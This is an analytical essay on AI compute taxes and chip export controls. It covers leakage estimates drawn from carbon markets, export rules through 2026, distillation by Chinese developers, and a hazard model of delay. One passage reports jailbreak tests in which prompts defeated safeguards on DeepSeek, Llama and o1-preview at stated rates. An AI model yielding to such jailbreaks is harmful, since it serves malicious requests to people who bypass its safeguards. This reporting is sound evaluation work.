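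A speed-up this large would be hard to explain if labor and compute were strong complements. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labor could only double research effort if experiment compute stayed on its old path. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, either the elasticity would have to be higher or researchers would need extra compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that extra compute is the explanation, since a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Counting that compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, and Tadepalli concludes that this result favors rules that restrict research compute.

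Outsiders can't choose between these explanations on the published evidence. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), which is the part a tax designer would most want to read.

How long a tax's effect lasts also depends on whether AI research can keep accelerating without more compute. In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it could if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many tests, made research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual gain since early 2025 at about 9 percent per point, and rising. Below 15 percent, progress still depends on growth in compute, so a tax that slows that growth keeps slowing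 research. Once the gain reaches 15 percent, research can accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips, because each better model speeds up work on the next. A tax could still postpone that acceleration by shrinking the stock, but it couldn't prevent it.

To have even that effect, the tax must cover the compute that runs AI researchers inside the company. A token tax or a tax on training runs alone would miss that compute. If a tax covered experiments but not AI researchers, a developer could use the untaxed AI labor to reduce the compute its experiments need.

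## Estimate how much activity moves to other countries

A developer that can't replace compute may still be able to buy it where the tax doesn't apply. The leakage rate is the share of the reduction in compute use inside the taxed area that is offset by increases outside it. If a tax cuts compute use at home by 100 units and raises it abroad by 20, the leakage rate is 20 percent.

Compute moves abroad when a company builds its next data center in another country. It also moves when customers switch to foreign AI companies, which then need more compute. Even if neither happens, a tax that reduces demand for chips at home lowers their price, so untaxed buyers purchase more.

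### How cheaper chips raise use abroad

In the earlier example of a country that buys half the world's chips, a 20 percent tax raises its buyers' price by 12 percent. Sellers receive 8 percent less, and foreign buyers pay that lower price. With a demand elasticity of 1 everywhere, purchases fall by 12 percent at home and rise by 8 percent abroad. The increase abroad offsets two thirds of the cut at home, so world production falls by only 2 percent.

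For a small tax, the general formula is:

leakage rate = foreign share × demand elasticity / (supply elasticity + foreign share × demand elasticity)

The foreign share is the fraction of the world's chips that untaxed buyers purchase. The table keeps the demand elasticity at 1.

| Supply elasticity | Taxed buyers have 50% of the market | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (factories at full capacity) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
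| 0.25 | 67% | 50% | 29% |
| 3 (several years later) | 14% | 8% | 3% |

During a shortage, a national tax can change who gets the chips but not how many there are. Once factories have had time to adjust, most of the drop in domestic chip purchases becomes a drop in world production. Export licenses keep some of the chips that domestic buyers give up from going to Chinese buyers, but this affects where compute moves abroad more than how much of it moves.

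### What happened when governments priced carbon

No one has measured leakage from a compute tax, but economists have studied leakage from climate policy for decades. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of carbon markets, where companies need a permit for each ton they emit. Leakage rates in the 25 modeling studies with comparable estimates ranged from −8 to 90 percent and averaged 27 percent. A negative rate means that emissions also fell outside the market, for example because cleaner technology spread. Most earlier estimates were between 5 and 25 percent.

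Studies of what happened after carbon markets opened often find less leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates of the effect on international trade and found a combined effect that was close to zero and not statistically significant. Much of this evidence comes from the early years of the European market, when governments gave vulnerable industries many free permits. Energy was also a small share of many companies' costs, and some could pass the carbon price on to customers. These studies look at particular companies or trade flows, so they can't rule out leakage through the rest of the economy.

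Across 25 estimates from four studies, carbon markets significantly increased investment outside the regulated area. China's pilot markets had this effect even though permits cost only about $5 per ton on average. Many models don't capture this effect because they are built on the assumption that capital stays where it is.

The investment results matter most for AI because much of its capacity is new, and companies could have built it elsewhere. An evaluator who checked only whether existing data centers had closed might find no leakage, even if companies were building new ones abroad. However, the carbon studies found that industries needing less capital moved more readily, so data centers, which need a great deal of capital, may move less readily.

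Electricity may be a closer comparison to compute than factory goods are, since both cross borders almost instantly. Chen and colleagues cite a model by Caron and colleagues that estimated 45 percent leakage from California's carbon market, mostly through electricity from other states. Studies of the carbon market in the northeastern United States found that coal plants outside it generated slightly more power. The estimated increase from gas plants was larger but too uncertain to rule out no change.

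### Why exposed industries need a lower tax

Cement shows how much leakage can reduce the best tax rate. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2016) modeled how American cement makers would respond to a carbon price. Ships can bring foreign cement to coastal markets, but hauling it far inland is expensive.

If each ton of carbon dioxide does $45 of damage, the best tax is only $15 per ton inland and $5 on the coast, according to *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights. Both rates are below the damage because a few companies dominate each market and already produce less than would be best for society, and a tax makes them produce still less. The coastal rate is lower still because a tax there also leads buyers to replace American cement with equally polluting imports.

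Adding a charge on the carbon in imported cement raises the best coastal tax from $5 to $25. That increase measures the effect of leakage better than the gap between coastal and inland rates does, because coastal markets are also more competitive. Setting the tax equal to the damage can be worse than having no tax. Microeconomic Insights reports that, with damage of $30 per ton, making companies pay the full amount without a border charge would have cost society $18 billion.

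The part of this result that comes from market power applies less well to AI safety. Cement makers that restrict output emit less carbon, but an AI developer that sells less may use the freed compute for capability research.

### Whether computation moves more easily than cement

If only transport costs mattered, computation would move abroad much more easily than cement production. Sending results by cable costs very little, and training runs and experiments don't have to be near customers. The developer of an open model also publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download the model and run it anywhere.

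Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have already built products on open Chinese models. These developers benefit from training compute that others paid for in China. An American tax on training would make this more attractive, and customs would not record the downloads as imports.

Building new capacity abroad is harder because it takes chips, power and permits, which can all be scarce outside the taxing country too. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, found that many jurisdictions around the world had already halted data center construction, and that power shortages and other constraints were delaying more projects. So companies couldn't move much new capacity abroad in the first year of a sudden tax unless they already had sites ready.

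Permits may be a weaker barrier than they appear. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, equal to only about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. If foreign bans are as easy to avoid, they won't stop companies from relocating. Scarce power can also push companies out of the taxing country, because a developer waiting years for a grid connection at home has a reason to look abroad even without a tax. Daly and Cooper (2026) reported in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that the U.S. Senate passed a bill in November 2026 to speed up energy permits. If it becomes law, it would weaken that reason to leave.

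How much activity moves also depends on the size of the tax. A company can offset Virginia's electricity tax by moving to a site where power costs 1.1 cents less per kilowatt-hour. That site could easily be in a neighboring state, where the company would be under the same federal law and have the same access to chips. Faivre and Cen warn that electricity or water taxes may lead companies to look for the jurisdiction with the lowest rate. For a state tax, an official should therefore count growth in other states as leakage too.

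### Weigh moved compute by how dangerous it is

A unit of compute abroad may be more or less dangerous than the unit it replaces. The net effect of the tax is:

net reduction = reduction at home × (1 − leakage rate × relative risk)

Relative risk is the danger from one unit of compute abroad divided by the danger from one unit at home. If a tax cuts use at home by 100 units and 20 percent of that moves to countries where compute is twice as risky, the net reduction in danger is equivalent to removing 60 units at home. If compute in those countries is five times as risky, the tax leaves total danger unchanged, and above that ratio it increases total danger.

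The break-even relative risk is 1 divided by the leakage rate. At the average modeled rate for carbon markets, 27 percent, the tax helps as long as compute abroad is less than 3.7 times as risky as compute at home. At the 67 percent in the chip example, the limit is 1.5 times.

Compute moves abroad through different channels and ends up with different people, so each channel needs its own estimate. Suppose that for every 100 units cut at home, American developers move 20 to their own foreign data centers, where slightly weaker security makes each unit 1.1 times as risky. Another 10 go to foreign rivals, where each unit is three times as risky. The developers' moved compute cancels 22 units of the reduction, and the rivals' compute cancels 30 despite being half as much. The remaining reduction in risk is equivalent to cutting 48 units at home.

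Nobody has measured relative risk either. It depends on how carefully the foreign developer works, how well it protects its models from theft, and how capable those models are. A careless developer that is far behind might only reproduce abilities that others already have, so its extra compute could be less dangerous at first than the leader's. As it catches up, its carelessness becomes more dangerous. The calculation also leaves out how a stronger foreign rival changes the behavior of developers at home, an effect the racing models describe.

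### Slowing American developers may also slow Chinese ones

Leakage can also be negative. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that restrictions on American developers would slow Chinese developers too, because Chinese developers learn from American algorithms and use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American companies improve their models more slowly, Chinese companies will have less to distill or steal.

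The AI Futures Project estimates the raw American lead at 4 to 8 months, but expects that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted. This implies that Chinese developers would then advance at only one third to two thirds of their present pace.

A tax would slow American developers without stopping them. With a six-month American lead, a complete American halt would cut the Chinese pace in half. If smaller slowdowns have proportional effects, slowing American progress by 10 percent would slow Chinese progress by 5 percent. The lead would shrink each year by 5 percent of a year's progress, or about 0.6 months, and would last ten years. Under Gan's elasticity, a 20 percent cut in research compute slows research by about 11 percent, which would use up the lead in a little over nine years. If the American slowdown had no effect on China, the lead would last less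 than five years.

These figures are generous because they assume that Chinese developers get none of the freed chips and that neither side's progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research. They also depend on an estimate of one year that comes from forecasters' judgment.

Reporting on distillation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, and reports that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals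 to developers short of compute because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it repeatedly.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. The documents show that companies distill, but not how much slower those companies would be if they couldn't, so they don't establish which account is right. Several of the examples involve small, specialized models and American models that were no longer the best available. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it still requires advanced chips.

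Slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones considerably if the official is right, but if the other two are right, Chinese developers would keep more of their pace and the lead would shrink faster. In the example with a net reduction of 48 units, suppose slower American progress sets foreign rivals back as much as losing 15 units of compute would. At three times the risk per unit, that adds 45 and brings the net reduction to 93, so an evaluator who ignored this effect would miss almost half of the benefit.

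### The fear of losing the lead

Critics of a tax in one country worry that less careful developers will get ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), takes a form of this worry seriously while arguing for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless.

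The AI Futures Project has two replies. First, the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Second, racing ahead might give China the same models soon afterward, because American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign government's spies. Going more slowly while improving security could give the United States a larger lead when it matters most.

The first reply applies less well to a tax than to the group's proposed rules, which would limit how much of their compute companies use for research. When such a rule ends, a company can quickly switch chips from serving customers back to research. But if a tax has kept companies from building data centers, building them after its repeal can take years. A government that wants to keep the option of speeding up should therefore be wary of a tax that works mainly by reducing construction.

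Even if the United States uses its lead well, the lead may be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the lead allows, so he thinks international coordination is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

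### Ways to reduce leakage

A government can tax AI where people use it. Under the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, a company owes tax in the customer's country, so moving its data centers doesn't lower the bill. But a business can avoid the tax by running an open model on its own machines. Smaller countries may also face retaliation, as they did when the United States threatened tariffs over taxes on digital services. And since research experiments have no customer, a tax on use doesn't apply to them, so companies can still run them where compute is cheapest.

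Another approach is to tax companies by nationality. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He objected to a planned data center in Finland but didn't say how the tax would work or when it would start. He said he was concerned that China would take the data centers, and Daly and Cooper report that he urged American communities to welcome them. On its own, such a tax would bring data centers to the United States but do little to reduce compute.

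If the United States taxed the compute American companies own abroad at the same rate as compute at home, those companies would have no tax reason to build abroad. Foreign rivals still wouldn't pay the tax, and an American developer could avoid it by renting from a foreign owner, unless it also covered rented compute. Companies might even move their headquarters. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms favor countries with lower tax rates.

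Border charges make foreign sellers pay as well. In the carbon models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, they lowered the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points, which would reduce a 27 percent rate to about 19 percent. For AI, a border charge would tax imported services according to the compute used to provide them. Officials could use sales records to estimate the compute used to answer customers, but they would also need to know how much was used to train the model and how to divide that amount among sales in many countries. An open model that is free to download has no sales to tax. The charge also would not affect a foreign developer that sells mainly at home, or stop chip makers from selling more cheaply to untaxed buyers.

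Taxing chips jointly would reach those buyers. In the carbon models, covering another 10 percentage points of the world's emissions reduced leakage by nearly 5 points. Chen and colleagues also cite Paroussos and colleagues, who estimate that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined Europe's efforts, and Boeters and Bollen, who show that unless fuel exporters also join, the fuel that one group of countries stops buying becomes cheaper for everyone else.

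Chip-producing countries have a similar position in the market for compute. A few places, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, supply most of the advanced chips, the memory they use or the machines that make them. If they taxed chips at the factory, buyers everywhere would face the same tax and couldn't avoid it by moving a data center. Each producer would also collect revenue, which gives it a reason to take part. But a country that stayed out could win orders from the others, and in a shortage the tax would still come mostly out of chip makers' profits. China's chip makers wouldn't pay the tax unless China joined, and any rise in the world price would help them sell more.

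## Judge chip export limits separately

A joint tax would make chips more expensive for every buyer, while an export limit makes them scarcer in some countries and, if anything, more plentiful elsewhere. The limit's effect on safety depends on who falls behind and on how the developers ahead of them use their lead.

Suppose buyers in a restricted country want 100,000 chips a year at $30,000 each, and an export limit lets only 50,000 through. With a demand elasticity of 1, the price doubles to $60,000. The extra $30,000 per chip, $1.5 billion in all, goes to whoever controls the supply, such as a licensed seller, a distributor in a third country or a smuggler. A tax of $30,000 per chip would have cut purchases just as much and raised the $1.5 billion for a government.

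If factories are at full capacity, the other 50,000 chips go to unrestricted buyers. If those buyers were already buying 900,000 chips, the price they pay falls by about 5 percent. Developers worldwide have as much compute in total as before, so an export limit is partly a subsidy to the developers it favors.

The official aim of chip export limits is a national lead in AI, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that writes the export rules, justifies on national security grounds in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The latest controls also reflect growing concern about the misuse of AI for hacking and bioweapon design, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

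### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The first broad controls, in October 2022, required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by making slightly weaker versions for Chinese buyers. A year later, citing China's military modernization, BIS (2023) tightened the rules, and those versions needed licenses too. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more goods made abroad. The next month, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a worldwide licensing system and covered some advanced models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework.

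In August 2025, President Trump then offered to allow sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in return for the government receiving 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's complaint that the government had stated an "expectation" of payment but published no regulation requiring it.

The January 2026 arrangement has a firmer legal basis. BIS used to deny licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips by default, and it now reviews applications case by case. Because an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to enter the United States on their way to China, and they incur the 25 percent chip tariff on entry. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) rules out the refund that importers can often claim when they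 re-export goods, so the import duty works as an export fee. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips are routed through the United States and taxed as imports.

Because of the tariff's exemptions, hardly anyone else pays it. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers brought $143.2 billion of processing units into the country in the first half of 2026 and paid almost no tariff on them. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If customs valued those chips at their sale price, about $600 million of the scarcity gain went to the US Treasury as duty, as much as Virginia keeps from its electricity tax in a year.

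The newest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, deals with rented chips. A Chinese company that rents chips in a third country never takes delivery of them, so controls on shipments could miss it. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around existing restrictions. The rule requires a license for chips going to any data center that supplies "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

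"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s at one data center or across linked ones.

| Where the chips go | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 class, from the United States to China | Case-by-case license, with a 25% duty on entry to the United States |
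| More powerful chips, to China | License, which BIS presumes it will deny |
| Chinese companies' operations in other countries | License, which BIS presumes it will deny |
| Data centers anywhere that serve Chinese companies above the threshold | License |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | License, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies |
| Data centers in the United States | No export license and no duty |

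The November rule also formally repeals most of the January 2025 framework. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The legal status of their earlier deals is in dispute. BIS (2026) maintained in May 2026 guidance that chips for Chinese companies had needed licenses all along, wherever the companies operated, but Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's assertions about past rentals contestable. The rule could still change, since BIS is taking comments until January 19.

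The safety argument for these limits rests on the premises that they slow the restricted developers, that this widens the leader's margin, and that the leader uses that margin to work on safety.

### How much compute Chinese developers still get

American licenses have brought few chips to China so far. In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that the number was very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Deliveries began in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

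By November, several big internet companies had about 10,000 of these chips each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, AsiaOne reported. Nvidia then stopped shipping without saying why. (The figures are hard to reconcile, because 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. Most of that stock can't have come from the quarter's licensed sales.) For this class of chip, Beijing's import policy was a tighter limit than Washington's licensing.

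Chips that reach China without a license may matter more than licensed ones. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up there. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is about a million chips. The estimate is uncertain because the trade is hidden, but even if it is several times too high, the number of unlicensed chips would still exceed licensed deliveries.

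Chinese developers also buy domestic chips, which James says have taken over the Chinese market. Export limits protect Chinese chip makers from their strongest competitor, much as a tariff would, and Beijing's own restrictions on the H200 add to that protection. The export limits therefore have their largest effect in the first years, before domestic production catches up.

Chinese developers may still be short of compute. An Epoch AI survey of large AI computers in 2025 found that the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China had 15 percent, though the survey covered no more than a fifth of the world's total. China's share would probably have been larger without the export limits.

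### What scarcity did to their research

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer working around the limits. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a model on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which V3 matched or beat on most tests.

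Only part of that saving was a response to the limits. DeepSeek's engineers made up for the slow links by reserving part of each chip for communication and moving data while calculations continued. They also stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. But much of the saving came from a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, and developers with plenty of chips used similar designs.

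In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem but the ban on advanced chips was. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute for the same result, because their methods and data were less efficient.

Scarcity also affects how a company divides its compute. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI devoted large amounts of compute to next-generation research, while serving customers took up most of his own team's compute. Gan's racing developers would instead give up customers before research. If Lin's description is typical, the limits slow capability research more than the overall shortage suggests, but they slow safety research in the same way.

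DeepSeek's efficiency affects how much the November threshold allows in practice. A set of 760 chips as fast as DeepSeek's, at one rented data center, could repeat V3's final training run in about five months. V3 is now an old model, and the calculation leaves out the experiments that preceded the run. Still, a fixed threshold allows more each year as algorithms improve.

### Whether scarce chips changed their safety work

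Chinese developers published more about safety while chips were scarce. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released a framework for managing severe risks in July 2025. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model that September, eight months after releasing the model. Government policy and international attention could explain all of this even if the chip shortage had no effect.

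In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so its choice of comparisons deserves some scrutiny.

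Cisco's January 2025 jailbreak test is a useful check because it included an American model with poor safeguards. Jailbreaks succeeded on all 50 harmful requests with DeepSeek's R1, on 96 percent with Meta's Llama 3.1 and on 26 percent with OpenAI's o1-preview. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek but did hardly better. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index of company safety practices shows a similar pattern. DeepSeek and Zhipu got an F, while Meta and xAI, two of the world's largest chip buyers, got a D.

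These comparisons don't isolate the effect of scarce chips. The companies also differ in age, staff, national law and willingness to publish, and several release open models, whose safeguards users can remove. A better test would compare safety staff and pre-release testing at Chinese developers that stockpiled chips before the October 2023 rule and at similar developers that didn't. For now, someone judging the limits shouldn't assume they make restricted developers either more careful or less careful.

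### How many months the limits add to the lead

Suppose the limits halve the research compute of Chinese developers who would otherwise have kept pace with American ones. With Gan's elasticity of one half, Chinese progress slows to 71 percent of the American pace, and the American lead grows by about 3.5 months a year.

But the AI Futures Project estimates that American models and algorithms account for about half of China's pace. If the limits slow only the other half, the lead grows by 1.8 months a year. Distillation takes chips too, so the true figure is probably between the two.

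Four years at 1.8 months a year would add up to about seven months, within the four to eight months the group gives for today's lead. This match is weak evidence that the limits caused the lead, because the early rules let Nvidia sell chips nearly as good as the banned ones, and nobody knows whether American developers would have been ahead anyway. It does suggest that the limits could account for much of this small lead.

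### Whether leaders spend a lead on safety

A few developers have held back a trained model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety testing and further training. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company wrote in 2023 that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

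Anthropic's account fits the third premise well, because the company waited while it was ahead and stopped waiting when others caught up. But in both cases the company only delayed releasing a model and did not stop capability research. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next training run goes further.

Export limits don't slow American developers, and the rivals that ended Anthropic's wait were American. In Gan's model, if all three racing developers are American, another month of delay must still reduce hazard by 8.25 percent to be worthwhile. If a Chinese developer is an equal fourth contender, the required reduction rises to 4 × 0.25 plus 0.075 × 3 × 50, or 12.25 percent. Shutting that developer out completely would restore the 8.25 percent threshold and lower the chance of disaster from 81 to 75 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule.

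Real export limits slow the fourth developer without removing it, so the benefit would be less than those six points. They also make chips slightly cheaper for the American developers still in the race.

The lead is worth much more if a government makes companies use it. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a domestic system of enforced risk limits lowers the chance of disaster from 75 percent to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Export limits might give such a system more time, but without that system, the safety case for them depends on companies choosing to wait.

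### Rivalry and the chance of an agreement

Critics worry that the limits make a joint slowdown less likely. A government that sees its rival trying to hold it back has reason to treat AI as a contest, build its own supply chain and distrust proposals to slow down together. Nanos and colleagues write of an "Intelligence War" and expect more American legislation. The November rule came out the same week Trump was due to visit China, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response.

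Defenders reply that the limits give the United States something to trade. Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, so the two governments have already treated chip access as negotiable. Yet Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which suggests that it valued the concession less than Washington expected. The offer will be worth even less as China's own chips improve. The conditions in BIS's January rule protect American supply and screen out military and unauthorized users, but they don't require the buyer to test its models or limit their risks. So far, then, the United States has not used chip access to obtain safety commitments.

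Smuggling makes an agreement harder to verify. The AI Futures Project calls chips outside an agreement's monitoring "dark compute." Smuggled chips start out hidden because they lack the record of who received them that a licensed sale creates. If a million chips have been smuggled into China, American negotiators would have to worry about hardware that neither government could fully account for. Export limits that buyers easily evade add to this problem, though strict enforcement would reduce it.

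How much this matters depends on what an agreement could achieve. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States can gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Suppose three more years of export limits would add six months to the American lead, and an agreement would provide five years of slower development. If a month of added lead is as useful as a month of slower development, reducing the chance of an agreement by 10 percentage points would cancel the limits' benefit. If the limits instead raise that chance by 10 points because they are useful in bargaining, they are worth twice as much as the added lead alone.

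## Compare what delay buys with what moved compute buys

The value of a month of slower development depends on how much of the danger is state risk, which builds up every month, and how much is step risk, which comes with each gain in capability. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) draws the same distinction for technology in general.

Suppose a model in use has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each month, and training its successor has a 5 percent chance. If nobody learns anything during a six-month delay before training the successor, the delay adds about 6 percent of state risk and leaves the step risk at 5 percent, so the total risk rises.

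Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue on similar grounds that faster technological development often lowers total risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous level and people will give up more for safety as they get richer. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the least risky growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. Their argument is about slowing all technology, which also postpones the inventions that make people safer. A compute tax slows only one technology, and it comes closest to their case when it holds back safety research as much as capability research.

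They also describe an exception in which speed itself adds step risk, because experimenting twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous per month. For example, if the monthly risk rises with the square of the pace, halving the pace cuts the monthly risk to a quarter and doubles the number of months, so the total risk halves. Gan assumes that step risk per month is proportional to the pace, which leaves out this benefit of going slower.

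*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delay also leaves people exposed for longer to asteroids and to dangerous technologies other than AI while they wait for an AI that might protect them. A realistic compute tax could add only a few months of this exposure, so the added risk is small unless one of those technologies is close to causing a disaster.

### How Gan's model weighs learning against exposure

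In Gan's allocation model, delay reduces risk if safety knowledge grows faster than exposure adds up. Three formulas describe a single developer:

pace of capability = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

knowledge gained per month = σ · y(s)

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) · pace] · e^(−S)

F is capability, which runs from 0, when AI automates coding, to 1, when it outperforms the top human experts. K is total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. ε is Gan's research elasticity of one half. The term φ(F) rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1, because better models speed up research.

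S is the stock of safety knowledge. A developer that gives safety research 5 percent of its compute adds σ = 0.086 units to S each month, and a higher safety share, s, raises that rate through y(s). Each additional 0.69 units of S halves the hazard in every later month. The monthly hazard consists of state risk, h, and step risk, k, which is multiplied by the pace. The monthly hazards sum to H, and the chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−H).

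The baseline is again the AI Futures Project's worked example, which assumes 18 months at full speed and a 75 percent chance of disaster, or around 40 percent with enforced risk limits. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example". Gan added other assumptions, including that half of the hazard is state risk and that three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability scale, which lasts about three months at full speed. All the chances of disaster in this section are scenario assumptions or follow from them, not estimates of the real danger.

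The value of σ matters most for a judgment about delay. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of disaster from 75 to 40 percent, although the AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent figure for risk limits, not for a pause. Because the model assumes that delay makes AI safer, it can't prove that claim, but it is useful for working out what else has to be true.

For a short pause, the condition is simple. Pausing pays if

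σ × hazard still ahead > state risk per month now

The table applies Gan's formulas to pauses at three points on the full-speed path, where the total hazard is 1.39. It assumes that models stay in use during the pause and that compute doesn't grow.

| When the pause begins | Hazard added per month | Hazard removed per month |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.002 | 0.119 |
| Month 15, halfway up the capability scale | 0.053 | 0.090 |
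| Month 17, three quarters of the way up | 0.183 | 0.057 |

An early pause does almost no harm, since the models are not yet very dangerous and nearly all the hazard lies ahead. By month 17 a pause does more harm than good, because it keeps a dangerous model in use and there is little hazard left to reduce.

The AI Futures Project concludes the opposite, that time is worth most late in the process, because going too fast is riskier then and smarter AI systems can help with safety research. Gan's baseline holds σ constant, so better models don't speed up safety learning. If they made that learning a little over three times as fast, the pause at month 17 would break even. The pause would also look better if the developer could switch off the dangerous model during it, or if the danger continued past month 18, when Gan assumes it ends.

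Delay can fail to reduce the hazard when safety research is unproductive. In one of Gan's comparisons, slowing capability research stops helping once the productivity of safety learning falls below about 16 percent of its baseline.

### Halve all the compute

The clearest example of pure delay is a measure that permanently halves a developer's compute without changing how the developer divides it. Gan calculates that a developer that halves the share of its compute that goes to capability research finishes in month 22.1 instead of month 18. Halving all its compute leaves capability research with the same amount, so the developer also finishes in month 22.1.

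In the extra 4.1 months, the developer gains 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month, or 0.35 in total, which lowers the hazard at completion by about 30 percent. The total hazard falls by only about 22 percent, because models spend longer in use at most of the levels and the early models get little of the added knowledge. The chance of disaster drops from 75 to 66 percent. In Gan's lower case, it drops from 25 to about 20 percent.

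Most of the delay comes early. The developer reaches the halfway point 3.7 months late but takes only about 11 days longer over the second half, where three quarters of the hazard lies. The AI Futures Project likewise objects that holding research to a constant percentage of compute gains most of its time at low capability levels. Gan's baseline counts those early months in full because it assumes that knowledge about weak models keeps its full value when stronger ones arrive. If that knowledge lost value, the halving would achieve less.

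The result depends even more on Gan's assumption that safety learning responds to safety's share of compute, not the amount. Under that assumption, halving the number of chips doesn't slow safety learning. In Jensen and colleagues' compute pricing model, safety depends on the amount.

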